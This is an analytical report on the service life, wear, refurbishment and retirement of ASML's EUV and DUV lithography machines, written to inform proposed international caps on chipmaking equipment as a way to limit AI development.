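# Service life, refurbishment and retirement of EUV lithography tools

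## EUV scanners and what it means to cap them

An EUV scanner prints chip patterns onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Chipmakers use these machines for the finest layers of their most advanced products, including the processors that train and run AI systems. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV scanners, so they are an attractive bottleneck for people who want states to agree on limits to AI. Some proposed agreements would restrict or monitor the machines.

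If deliveries of EUV scanners stopped, several hundred would still be operating in factories. That fleet might stay the same size for decades, or it might shrink as machines broke down and spare parts ran out. The effect of a limit on EUV scanners depends a good deal on which happens.

### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. For each layer, the factory, or fab, deposits a film on a silicon wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist and sends the wafer into a lithography machine. The machine projects a reduced image of a mask's pattern onto one small field of the wafer, then moves the wafer and exposes the next field. Other equipment develops the resist, etches the pattern into the film and strips off the remaining resist. The cycle then repeats with a new mask for the next layer. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report,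 the path from bare wafer to finished chips can take up to six months.

The smallest feature a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the feature size, λ the wavelength and NA the numerical aperture, a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process. ASML gives a resolution of 13 nm for its NXE machines, which have an NA of 0.33, and 8 nm for its newer EXE ("High NA") machines, which have an NA of 0.55. Both figures imply a k₁ of about 0.32, so nearly all of the gain comes from the larger NA.

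DUV tools, the older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (mostly at 248 or 193 nm), still print most layers. They can also print some of the finer features, but only if the chipmaker splits a layer's pattern over several masks and exposures. EUV usually prints the same layer in one exposure.

Air and glass absorb EUV light because of its short wavelength, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum, and the scanner uses mirrors where a DUV tool uses lenses. A powerful laser turns droplets of molten tin into plasma, which emits the light. These parts wear at very different speeds, and some are much easier to replace than others.

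An advanced chip has many layers that need EUV, each with its own pattern, so each wafer goes through the EUV scanners many times. A scanner's rated throughput is the number of these passes per hour, not the number of finished wafers. If a process needed 20 EUV exposures, for illustration, a scanner that handles 220 wafers an hour would supply enough exposures for 11 finished wafers an hour. ASML (2024) told investors that it expected new generations of both processors and memory to need more EUV layers. With a fixed fleet, each added layer would cut the number of wafers the industry could finish, even if no machine failed. Chipmakers could avoid that loss by staying with an older process.

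ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners because they are so hard to build. The company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years, and bought Cymer, a light-source specialist, to speed up work on the light source. It develops the optics with Carl Zeiss SMT, a German firm. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists among the company's risks its heavy dependence on a few suppliers of key components that have no second source. A new competitor would have to reproduce the work of those suppliers as well as ASML's. This concentration would make an EUV cap, meaning a limit that states agree to place on EUV scanners or their output, easier to monitor, because inspectors would have only one exporter of new machines to watch.

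### The models, and how many there are

ASML introduced the NXE platform in 2013 and shipped its first machine for mass production in 2018. The NXE:3400C serves the chip generations called 7 nm and 5 nm, names that no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. The NXE:3600D followed in 2021, for 5 nm and 3 nm, at 160 wafers an hour. The current model, the NXE:3800E, is for 2 nm. It reached its full specification of 220 wafers an hour in 2025, 37% more than the 3600D, and ASML has been upgrading machines already in customers' fabs to match. Two successors, the NXE:3800F and NXE:4200G, are in development.

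The EXE line is newer and slower than the NXE line. ASML's *Annual Report 2024* records the first High NA delivery. The EXE:5200B, which succeeded the original EXE:5000, shipped in April 2025 and processes 175 wafers an hour. That is 60% more than the EXE:5000, which implies about 110 for the older machine. ASML had expected the platform to enter mass production in 2027, but its *2026 second-quarter results* (2026) report that Intel had already qualified High NA for selected layers of its 18A process, on a product it makes in volume. In the first half of 2026, ASML's revenue was about €231 million per NXE machine and €396 million per EXE machine.

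There is no public register of EUV scanners, so any count has to come from ASML's yearly figures.

| Period | EUV scanners | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To end of 2018 | 27 | shipments, NXE:3400 series only |
| 2019 | 26 | shipments |
| 2020 | 32 | shipments |
| 2021 | 42 | shipments |
| 2022 | 54 | shipments |
| 2023 | 40–55 | estimate |
| 2024 | 44 | sales |
| 2025 | 48 | sales |
| January–June 2026 | 32 (29 NXE, 3 EXE) | sales |
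| July–September 2026 | 17 | sales |
| Total | about 360–380 | |

The 2023 entry is the weakest. ASML sometimes books a sale well after the machine has shipped, so shipments and sales for the same period can differ. ASML's *Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2024) reported 12 EUV machines shipped and revenue from 11. The *Annual Report 2024* notes a fall in NXE sales from 2023 to 2024, which suggests that 2023 sales were somewhat above 44, but some of the machines sold that year had probably shipped in 2022 and are already in the table. A range of 40 to 55 allows for both. The figure for the latest quarter comes from a single news report, HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026).

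The total also leaves out NXE machines from before the 3400 series, includes scanners in research centres and scanners that customers have not yet put into production, and does not subtract losses. ASML states that roughly 95% of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, but most of those are DUV tools, and EUV scanners have been in mass production for only about eight years. A fair guess is that roughly 350 to 380 EUV machines are working in autumn 2026.

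That number is growing fast. ASML sold 49 EUV scanners in the first nine months of 2026, one more than in the whole of 2025. ASML (2026) put its capacity for NXE machines at around 65 for the year, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and perhaps 110 in 2028. By October these plans looked too small. Customers kept raising their forecasts, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected the expansion to exceed 30% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The starting date of a cap therefore matters a great deal, because a fleet frozen at the end of 2027 would be more than a fifth larger than one frozen at the end of 2026.

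### What the published proposals say about chipmaking equipment

The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Its draft treaty lets member states trade AI chips and chipmaking equipment with each other under monitoring, and bars sales of either to outsiders. Officials would approve chip sales between members unless they had a reason to refuse, but equipment sales would carry no such presumption. MIRI treats them differently because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. The group is particularly worried that a country could join, build up a chip industry as the treaty allows, and then withdraw.

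This argument depends on how long the equipment lasts, and the commentary to the draft assumes that it lasts a long time. If a scanner could run for only five years without outside help, a country that withdrew would get only a few years' use from it, whereas a life of thirty years would make MIRI's caution seem understated.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out MIRI's fuller proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids the largest AI training runs, locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones from production onwards and applies export controls to "AI chips and chip manufacturing inputs". EUV scanners naturally count as such inputs. The halt would last as long as researchers need to make superintelligence safe. That could be decades, several times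 longer than any EUV scanner has yet worked in mass production.

An earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, goes further on factories. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list measures governments could take against chip production and grade how ready each one is. They rate watching for new fabs, and shutting fabs down in a way other states can verify, as highly ready. They give middling grades to restricting equipment, with EUV machines as their example, and to inspections that hold a fab to a maximum number of chips. They also sketch a moratorium on all new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily check. The age of the scanners would matter little during such a moratorium, but it would matter again once production resumed.

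Most other proposals focus less on the machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. They found that only two, the November 2025 MIRI agreement and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include export controls on fab equipment, and only those two cap chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chips is enough for now because nobody could secretly build a fab capable of making frontier AI chips. But they expect this to change if dangerous AI needs less computing power in the future, and suggest that inspectors could then track the manufacturing equipment as well.

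None of these papers proposes a rule on how old a machine may be, whether an owner may replace a worn-out one, or the terms for selling a used one. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has no category for any of the three. Their categories are broad (one of their sources alone lists up to a hundred policies), so they could have missed a minor clause in a treaty annex, but nobody has proposed such a rule as a separate policy.

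The drafts' existing language unintentionally covers some transfers of used scanners. A ban on transfers to outsiders would apply to used scanners as well as new ones. How the drafts treat sales of used scanners between members is less clear, because the worry that a member could build up capacity and then leave applies to old machines too. "Chip manufacturing inputs" could be read to include or exclude spare parts, and that choice would affect how long the fleet lasts more than most of what the drafts spell out.

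### Three kinds of cap

Since the drafts are silent, it helps to separate three rules that people could all describe as "capping EUV".

The simplest cap is a ban on new deliveries from ASML that lets owners keep the scanners they have. The number of machines could then only stay level or fall, but their output could still rise for a while. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades grew by 28% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, partly because customers wanted more wafers from machines they already had. A ban on deliveries that didn't cover upgrades would still let owners increase output this way.

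One-for-one replacement instead fixes the number of machines by letting an owner buy one scanner for each one it loses. Total throughput then depends on which model the owner may buy. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 NXE:3600D machines, which together handle 16,000 wafers an hour. If it replaced them all with NXE:3800Es, it would still have 100 machines, but they would handle 22,000 wafers an hour.

A ceiling on output would close that gap. Held to 16,000 wafers an hour, the same chipmaker could run all 100 of its old machines or 72 of the new ones. But the unit is hard to choose. Even published figures for rated throughput vary slightly. ASML's annual report gives 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E in one place, and Fouquet says 230 in another. Counting wafer visits also understates the output of High NA machines. If a layer needs two exposures on an NXE:3800E but one on an EXE:5200B, the NXE:3800E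 finishes that layer on 110 wafers an hour and the EXE:5200B on 175. Inspectors could count finished wafers or chips instead, as Barnett and colleagues suggest for fabs, but they would then be regulating the factory much more than the scanner.

### Two meanings of "no retirements"

The idea that retirements would stop under a cap is similarly ambiguous. Retirement here means permanent removal from production, so a scanner that is in storage or has gone to a new owner does not count as retired.

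One version is the prediction that, if no new machines were available, a chipmaker would keep every scanner it could still run, including slow ones it would otherwise have replaced. This is plausible under a ban on deliveries, but much less so under one-for-one replacement, where scrapping a slow machine may be the only way to get a fast one.

The other version is a legal rule that forbids owners to take a machine out of the fab. Negotiators might want this rule even in a treaty meant to restrain chipmaking, because inspectors can more easily account for a scanner they find in the same bay every month than for one in a crate. But a scanner would still stop printing if a vital part failed and nobody could supply another. The broken scanner would stay on the register, so the official count would hold steady while the fleet's output fell.

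## Which parts of an EUV scanner wear out and which can be replaced

Most of the wear in an EUV scanner happens in its light source, where a laser vaporises tin a short distance from a large mirror. Owners replace parts of the source every few weeks or months. The mirrors that direct the light to the wafer work in much cleaner conditions and last for years. The short life of the parts that fail most often is therefore a poor guide to how long the whole machine can run.

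### The light source

The light starts at the droplet generator, a heated vessel of molten tin. Gas pressure pushes the tin through a filter and a fine nozzle, and vibrations break the jet into even droplets. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) described an ASML source that used 50,000 droplets a second, each 27 micrometres across. Running continuously, it would use about 300 grams of tin a day. Droplet generators in customers' fabs ran for more than 700 hours on average, or about a month.

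Older droplet generators needed more attention than the one in the NXE:3400C. During a 21-day test described at the EUVL Symposium in 2011, engineers had to stop the generator twice to reload it. On the NXE:3400C, technicians can add solid bars of tin without depressurising the chamber. EUV Litho, a firm that runs EUV workshops, saw the new system on a factory visit in 2019 and described the droplet generator as a major source of downtime.

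A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it into a disc and then to turn it into plasma. The laser, a chain of amplifiers, is larger than the scanner and stands well away from the tin. Its optics and power supplies therefore presumably age much like those of other big industrial lasers, but there seems to be no public figure for its service life. Jens Brunne of Trumpf, the German firm that makes the laser, writes in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* that stronger lasers raised EUV source power from 250 to 600 watts, and that Trumpf's next design will be easier to service.

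The collector mirror gathers the EUV light and sends it into the scanner. It sits closest to the plasma, and a few nanometres of contamination can ruin it, according to Brunton's *What have materials got to do with it?* (2022). Feigl, Perske and colleagues, whose company coated and repaired collectors for early EUV machines, found in *LPP collector mirrors* (2013) that tin deposits cause most of the damage. They also saw damage from ions, oxidation and blisters, but all of it was in the top part of the coating.

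ASML protects the collector with hydrogen at about 100 pascals, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas slows the fast tin ions, and its flow carries tin vapour away from the mirror. Where tin does settle, single hydrogen atoms turn it into a gas called stannane, which the pumps remove:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

This protection has improved a great deal, as Fomenkov's figures for successive machines show.

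| Machine | Source power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to swap the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | 28 hours |
| NXE:3400C | over 250 W | not given | under 8 hours |

By 2021 the collector's reflectivity loss had fallen to 10% after 200 billion pulses, or 0.05% per billion, according to *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's summary of a talk by ASML's Matthew Graham. A source firing continuously at 50,000 pulses a second reaches 200 billion in 46 days. Real sources pause between exposures, so they take somewhat longer. Faster sources shorten that time. ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts by firing at 100,000 droplets a second, as Bits&Chips reported in *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. At that rate, 200 billion pulses take 23 days.

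Lifetimes in months can mislead for the same reason. The best collector that Feigl and colleagues knew of on an NXE:3100, a pre-production model, lasted about 11 months. That is much longer than 46 days, but the collector was exposed to only about 120 billion pulses, which a busy production source would fire in four weeks.

A scanner can keep running after a 10% loss of light by exposing each field more slowly, so that the resist still gets its full dose. The owner can then wait to replace the collector until the lost output costs more than the downtime. This makes a scanner's rated throughput a best case. The NXE:3800E's rating of 220 wafers an hour, for example, is for a clean collector (Maas, Lercel et al., 2023, *EUV Industrialization*).

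Before the NXE:3400C, technicians had to take apart a large part of the machine to replace the collector. ASML then added doors for access. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) gives replacement times of 48 hours for the old design and 8 to 10 hours for the new one. These are longer than Fomenkov's times, perhaps because they include diagnosis and recovery.

A worn collector can also be repaired. Feigl and colleagues found that cleaning and recapping the existing coating restored a collector to 90% of its original reflectance. Stripping the coating and applying a new one restored its full original reflectance. In their example, full recoating raised a repaired mirror's average reflectance from 39.8% to 43.8%. Ershov (2014), in *Method of and Apparatus for In-Situ Repair of Reflective Optic*, proposed cleaning the mirror with an ion beam without removing it from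 the vacuum. This is a Cymer patent application, so it doesn't show that fabs use the method.

Progress came from changes to the source as well as from better mirrors. Brunton writes that in 2018, collectors in the new 250-watt source started to degrade extremely fast after several hours of operation. ASML's engineers suspected heat, gas flow and mechanics before they traced the problem to chemistry. They solved it by changing the conditions in the source to suit the mirror. A more powerful source can cause a new kind of damage, and most of the people who can diagnose it work for ASML.

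Tin that escapes the hydrogen flow collects on hardware inside the source vessel, and technicians have to clean or replace that hardware. ASML split the vessel into modules for the NXE:3400C and gave the NXE:3800E a new module for managing tin.

### The mirrors between the source and the wafer

The light passes from the collector through the illuminator, a set of mirrors that shapes the beam. It then reflects off the mask and the projection mirrors on its way to the wafer. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (Van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021) gives the power at the mask as 50 watts for a 250-watt source. Most of the other 200 watts ends up as heat in the mirrors before the mask, so the illuminator bears a heavier heat load than the projection optics.

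Each mirror is a stack of 50 to 60 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, and each pair is less than 7 nm thick. The light reflects off every mirror in turn, so small losses add up. *Comparison of H2 and He carbon cleaning mechanisms* (2013) reports that the optical system has six to ten mirrors and that a loss of 1–2% on each is a significant problem. If six mirrors each reflected 1% less light than before, the wafer would get about 6% less light. If ten mirrors each reflected 2% less, it would get about 18% less.

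Carbon builds up when EUV light breaks down traces of organic vapour on a mirror's surface. Traces of water can oxidise the surface, and some tin drifts in from the source. ASML counters all three with low-pressure hydrogen (about 5 pascals). While the scanner is running, the EUV light turns some of this gas into plasma, and the plasma's reactive hydrogen cleans the mirrors by combining with carbon and tin to form gases that the pumps can remove. Hydrogen also reverses the oxidation.

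The same plasma can also damage the mirrors and the materials around them, and Van de Kerkhof and colleagues, most of whom worked at ASML, call it highly aggressive. Hydrogen can also enter a mirror, collect between the layers and push them apart. *A model for pressurized hydrogen induced thin film blisters* (2016) describes the resulting blisters as irreversible damage, and shows a mirror whose top pair of layers had lifted off. The hydrogen ions in that test had an energy of 200 electronvolts. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues estimate that ions in a scanner have about 1 electronvolt between pulses, and more for a moment after each pulse. The test therefore shows that blisters can form, but gives little indication of how soon they would form in a fab.

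Heat damages the mirrors more slowly. It makes the molybdenum and silicon mix where they meet, which shrinks the layers, and the mirror then reflects the right wavelength less well. In *Interference-governed electromagnetic-thermal coupling and heat transport in pulse EUV-irradiated multilayer nanofilms*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that a mirror with more layers reflects more light but also gets hotter, because each boundary between layers slows the escape of heat. This trade-off probably holds for real mirrors, but the simulated temperatures don't apply to them. The simulated pulses were 200 nanoseconds apart and hit a spot well under a millimetre wide, whereas a 250-watt scanner fires every 20,000 nanoseconds and spreads the light over a far larger area.

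*Dynamics of H atoms surface recombination in low-temperature plasma* (2022) gives a requirement that projection optics last up to about 30,000 hours, which is the closest thing to a published figure for the life of these mirrors. That is 3.4 years of continuous running, or 3.8 years at 90% availability, so scanners that went into mass production in 2018 should have passed it long ago. Reaching 30,000 hours has not ended the machines' service, either because their mirrors outlasted the requirement or because someone restored or replaced them. Public sources don't establish which.

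### Stages, pumps, electronics and software

The mask and wafer stages carry the mask and the wafer through the exposure at high acceleration. Maas and colleagues report that the top module of the NXE:3800E, which contains the mask stage, completed more than 50 million cycles in testing without trouble. If one cycle is one scan of the mask, a scanner processing 220 wafers an hour, with 96 fields per wafer, completes 50 million cycles in about 100 days. The test was a good check for early failures, but it can't show how a stage behaves after ten years.

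Contact also wears the surface that holds the wafer. Friction and corrosion of the wafer table were a serious problem in ASML's DUV tools. Brunton describes two remedies: tougher coatings and a service procedure that restores a worn coating to its original state. Sensors degrade too, so ASML's engineers sometimes build in duplicates. *The House of Re-use* (Calon, Platz and Quesada Ortega, 2023) gives the example of a machine that switches to a spare alignment mark on a sensor when the one in use has degraded.

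Vacuum pumps have fast-moving parts that wear, but technicians can replace the whole pump. Workshops can also refurbish electronics. Neways, a Dutch supplier, describes in *Refurbishment of ASML lithography control units* how it upgrades used control cabinets, tests them and returns them to service in as-new condition. For both pumps and electronics, the supply of spares probably matters more than wear.

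Software doesn't wear out, but a scanner needs it to diagnose faults and to recalibrate after a repair. An owner with every spare part might still be unable to repair the scanner without the right programs.

### Which losses could end a machine

An EUV scanner's parts fall into three groups by how long they last and how hard they are to replace. Published figures are good for the first group and poor for the other two.

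| Group | Parts | Life | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumables | tin, droplet generator, collector | weeks to months | refill, swap, clean or recoat |
| Replaceable modules | drive laser, source vessel, stages, pumps, electronics | probably years | repair or exchange |
| Parts that might end the machine | illumination and projection optics, main frames | years at least, upper limit unknown | uncertain |

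ASML can in principle replace the projection optics in an old scanner, even though their shape has to be almost perfect and ASML has no second source for them. The factory already handles the optics as a separate module when it builds a new scanner. Maas and colleagues show engineers measuring the finished optics separately while others test the stages and the light source. There seems to be no public account of anyone replacing the optics in a customer's fab, so the cost and the downtime are unknown.

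Old mirrors could also be restored. Rigaku's *Refurbishing Used Optics* describes a test in which the company etched the coating off EUV mirrors and applied a new one, five times. The mirrors ended up slightly rougher and lost 1.2% of their reflectivity. If each of six mirrors lost 1.2%, the system would lose about 7% of its light, which an owner could tolerate. But Rigaku, which sells this service, reports only reflectivity and roughness, and a projection mirror also has to keep its exact shape. The full recoating by Feigl and colleagues doesn't test this either, because it was done on a collector, which gathers light but doesn't form an image. A mirror with blisters or shrunken layers may therefore be recoverable, even if the damage to its coating is irreversible, but nobody has publicly shown that a recoated projection mirror can print at 13 nm.

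Frames are better candidates for repair. Calon and colleagues, engineers at ASML, worked on the metrology frame of a DUV tool, the structure that carries the projection lens and measuring systems. Frames returned during upgrades didn't fit any other model, and ASML would have scrapped 13 tons of them a year. The team found that machining extra features into the used frames made them fit both older and newer machines. Corrosion had built up in the water-cooling channels, and each cleaning removed 0.1 mm of metal. This limits how many times a frame can be cleaned, but it can clearly be reused at least once.

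ASML's design rules also require all spare parts to be repairable and engineers to have a feasible repair for every failure they have identified but not designed out. The rules don't cover unforeseen failures or parts that ASML doesn't treat as spares, but they make it unlikely that a scanner would become unusable because one small component couldn't be repaired.

I think a scanner that loses its optics or a frame can still be repaired if replacements are available and affordable.

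As long as Zeiss makes the mirrors and ASML fits them, an owner can probably have a scanner with damaged optics repaired by paying enough. If a fire or flood ruined several large modules at once, the repair could cost as much as a new scanner. Under an EUV cap, owners might still pay for the repair, because they couldn't buy a new scanner.

### How a scanner outlives its parts

ASML groups components with similar lifetimes in the same module so that technicians can replace them together. After eight years of operation, a scanner may be on its thirtieth or fortieth collector and have a newer laser and repaired stages. The parts as old as the scanner itself are then mostly its frames and perhaps its optics.

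A simple formula shows what limits such a machine. Suppose that part i fails rᵢ times per year of running and that each failure stops the scanner for tᵢ years. The share of time the scanner is available is then

A = 1 / (1 + Σ rᵢtᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the parts. The age of the machine doesn't appear in it. As long as new parts are as good as the old ones and arrive as quickly, availability stays the same in year 5 and year 25. Repair time matters as much as wear. Take a part that fails once in five years. If a replacement takes two days, the failures cost about 0.1% of the scanner's time. If the owner has to wait six months for the part, they cost 9%. If no part ever comes, a single failure ends the machine, unless the owner takes the part from another scanner.

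ASML re-used 85% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories in 2021 and 87% in 2022, and aimed for 95% by 2025 (Middleton, 2023, *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra*). These figures cover all of ASML's machines, so the rate for EUV parts alone may differ.

New modules can also make a scanner perform better than when it shipped. Maas and colleagues showed an NXE:3600D with a more reflective collector processing 185 wafers an hour in ASML's factory, compared with its rating of 160. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NXE:3800E's source exceeded 500 watts with a better droplet generator, laser and collector. These are mostly parts that wear out or need service anyway, but the rest of the machine has to handle the extra light. In February 2026, the market research firm TrendForce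 pointed to thermal limits in older models and expected ASML to concentrate its 1,000-watt upgrade on the NXE:3800E and High NA machines.

### What became of the oldest EUV machines

ASML (2006) announced that it had shipped two "alpha demo tools", the first EUV scanners to expose full-size fields. One went to a state university college in Albany, New York, and the other to the research institute imec in Leuven, Belgium. Neither was for production. The NXE:3100 followed in 2010. According to WikiChip, ASML shipped six, with 10-watt sources and a throughput of at most 10 wafers an hour. Chipmakers used them to develop their processes. ASML upgraded at least some of them at customers' sites with longer-lasting light sensors made by imec.

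There seems to be no public record of what finally happened to any of these eight machines. Owners may have scrapped them, stored them or returned them to ASML for parts. Because throughput was so low, owners had good reason to give the machines up even if they still worked, so their disappearance is weak evidence of wear.

IBM and imec both moved to newer EUV scanners when better models were available, and neither case shows that an old scanner had worn out. IBM's researchers in Albany used an NXE:3300B for six years. ASML first shipped that model in early 2013, according to slides published by EUV Litho. IBM Research called its machine the longest continuously running EUV tool at any customer site. IBM had used it for its first 7 nm transistors in 2015, and replaced it with an NXE:3400 because it wanted the latest model for later work. Imec installed an NXE:3400B, according to Silicon Semiconductor.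 *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* describes work that imec did on an NXE:3400C and presented in 2024.

These early machines also did little work by today's standards. Going by Fomenkov's figures, all EUV scanners together exposed about 2 million wafers from 2011 to 2017. In 2022, according to Maas and colleagues, 51 scanners each exposed more than half a million, so four of them did as much in a year as the whole early fleet had done in seven. Six years of use in a research centre is therefore weak evidence of how a scanner would hold up over six years in a busy fab.

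Neither ASML nor Zeiss appears to have published a design life for an EUV scanner or its optics. The best direct evidence is the age of the oldest production machines, which are eight or nine years old. Fomenkov dates the first NXE:3400B to 2017, while ASML dates its first mass-production shipment to 2018. Some machines in ASML's older DUV line, the PAS 5500, have run for decades, but they don't have the tin plasma or the mirrors in hydrogen that EUV scanners have.

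Availability figures don't yet show any sign of ageing. The average was about 75% in 2019, or 85% excluding time spent on upgrades, according to Cutress. It ranged from 75% to 95% in 2021, and SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, put it a little below 90% in 2022. So far, problems with new machines have reduced availability more than ageing has. The newest machines, the High NA scanners, were available only 84% of the time in July 2026, according to van Gerven's *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (2026), and ASML hopes to reach 93% eventually. But ASML has added new scanners to the fleet every year, and the growing number of newer machines could hide a decline in the oldest ones. Separate figures for the scanners shipped in 2017 and 2018 would be much more useful than a fleet average.

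## How older lithography tools have been kept in use for decades

EUV scanners are too new to show how lithography machines hold up after twenty or thirty years, so the longest record comes from DUV tools. ASML states that 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years were still active at the end of 2025. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) gave about the same share two years earlier and put the installed base at more than 5,000 machines at the end of 2022.

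But the 95% figure is partly an assumption, and it mixes nearly new machines with ones from the 1990s. The older machines also had a manufacturer that kept supporting them and new owners who wanted them, and EUV scanners may not have both.

### What the 95% figure counts

ASML's count of its machines still in use covers EUV scanners and DUV tools, including the PAS 5500 line launched in 1991, but leaves out models from the company's first seven years. ASML can tell fairly easily which machines under its service contracts are running. It assumes from past experience that 33% of the rest are still active.

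ASML doesn't say how many machines it no longer services, but a rough number follows from the other two. Let x be the unserviced share of all the machines sold, and suppose that every serviced machine is active. Then 67% of the unserviced machines account for all the losses:

1 − 0.67x = 0.95, so x ≈ 0.075

By this inference, ASML no longer services about 7.5% of the machines. If some serviced machines are idle, the share is smaller.

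The assumption about the unserviced machines has a limited effect on the active share, which would be 92.5% instead of 95% if none of them still worked and 100% if all of them did.

Many of the unserviced machines had probably stopped for good before their contracts ended, since an owner who shuts a machine down has no reason to keep paying for service. The 33% therefore doesn't measure a machine's chance of staying in use without ASML's service.

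The percentage is also based on the number of machines, not their output, so a tool that exposes a few hundred wafers a week presumably counts as much as one that runs day and night. It may soon be out of date, because ASML is revising its re-use targets and expects to stop publishing the figure.

### From a percentage to a yearly retirement rate

The useful quantity for a cap is the retirement rate h, the share of working machines permanently lost each year. Calculating h from the 95% figure requires knowing how long the machines have been in the field, and therefore when ASML sold them.

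ASML's yearly sales figures are spread across many documents. ASML (2000) reported shipping 217 machines in 1999, 22 of them used. ASML's *Form 20-F* for 2005 gives totals for 2001 to 2005, and its *Annual Report 2011* gives them for 2007 to 2011, including a low of 70 in 2009. ASML's *Summary US GAAP Consolidated Statements of Operations* gives 198 for 2017. ASML (2026) reported 380 new machines for 2024 and 300 for 2025.

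The table below groups these sales into five-year periods. Sales for eleven of the thirty years (1996–97, 2006, 2012–13 and 2018–23) are estimated by linear interpolation between the nearest known years. Where a total includes both new and used machines, 30 used machines are subtracted, which is about the average for the years when the two were published separately.

| Years of sale | New machines | Share of total | Age at end of 2025 |
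|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1,020 | 17% | 25–30 years |
| 2001–2005 | 850 | 14% | 20–25 years |
| 2006–2010 | 740 | 12% | 15–20 years |
| 2011–2015 | 770 | 13% | 10–15 years |
| 2016–2020 | 990 | 17% | 5–10 years |
| 2021–2025 | 1,640 | 27% | under 5 years |
| Total | about 6,000 | 100% | average 13.5 years |

The total is roughly consistent with Powers's figure for the installed base, which was more than 5,000 at the end of 2022. By these estimates, ASML had by then sold about 5,000 new machines since 1996 and a few hundred PAS 5500s before that.

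Six thousand machines with an average age of 13.5 years could have worked for about 81,000 machine-years between them. If 5% of them are gone, ASML's customers have lost about 300:

h ≈ 300 / 81,000 ≈ 0.37% a year

The true rate is slightly higher, because a lost machine stopped adding machine-years when it stopped running, but about 0.4% a year, or one machine in 250, is close enough. If every unserviced machine no longer runs, the rate rises to about 0.6%.

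This is an average over all ages, and it could hide a steep rise in the retirement rate late in life. More than a quarter of the machines are under five years old, and hardly anyone scraps a lithography machine that young. If every machine stopped working at age 28, only those sold in 1996 and 1997 would be gone, and ASML could still report that 94% or 95% of its sales from the past 30 years were active. If all 300 losses were machines more than 20 years old, the retirement rate past that age would be over 3% a year, eight times the average, because ASML's machines have accumulated only about 9,400 machine-years beyond age 20.

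The record of the PAS 5500 makes such a steep rise less likely. Most of these machines shipped between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, so they are among the oldest in the count. According to Powers, around 95% of them, about 1,800 machines, were still in use in 2023. In *Three decades of PAS 5500*, Hofman (2021) quotes a more cautious figure of more than 90% from Ted Shafer, who ran ASML's sales of older products. The cautious figure is easier to believe, because if the oldest machines had survived as well as the whole fleet, the newer ones would have to be going out of use just as fast, which would be strange.

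A loss of 5–10% over roughly 22 years is 0.2–0.5% a year. If most of the losses came after the machines turned 15, the rate in those later years could have been around 1.5%. An annual retirement rate of 0.3–1.5% therefore seems reasonable for a DUV tool in its third decade that ASML still supports. There is no record beyond 35 years, because no PAS 5500 is older than that.

Shafer's figure also counts a machine as still in use if ASML has rebuilt it as "the recycled heart of a new system". This is a fair way to count machines, since each old core becomes one working tool, but some of the tools counted share little more than a core with the machine ASML first sold.

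### The long career of the PAS 5500

The PAS 5500 grew out of research at Philips in the 1970s, and PAS stands for Philips Automatic Stepper. A stepper exposes one whole field of the wafer at a time and then moves to the next, but later models in the line scan the pattern across each field. ASML was a distant third in the lithography market, behind Nikon and Canon, when it shipped the first PAS 5500 to IBM's plant in Fishkill, New York, in May 1991. The new line moved ASML up to second place.

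The modular design of the PAS 5500 let ASML keep improving it. Early machines used i-line light at 365 nm, and later ones used 248 nm and then 193 nm light to print finer features. All of them handled wafers of up to 200 mm.

Then the leading chipmakers moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area and so yield far more chips each. ASML launched TWINSCAN, its first product for the larger wafers, in August 2000. It shipped 368 machines that year, nearly all of which must have been for 200 mm wafers, since TWINSCAN was so new. By 2006, ASML had shipped its 500th TWINSCAN and could describe the platform as the industry's standard for 300 mm wafers (ASML, 2007). Many PAS 5500s had therefore lost their place at the leading edge while still quite new, mainly because of the change in wafer size rather than wear.

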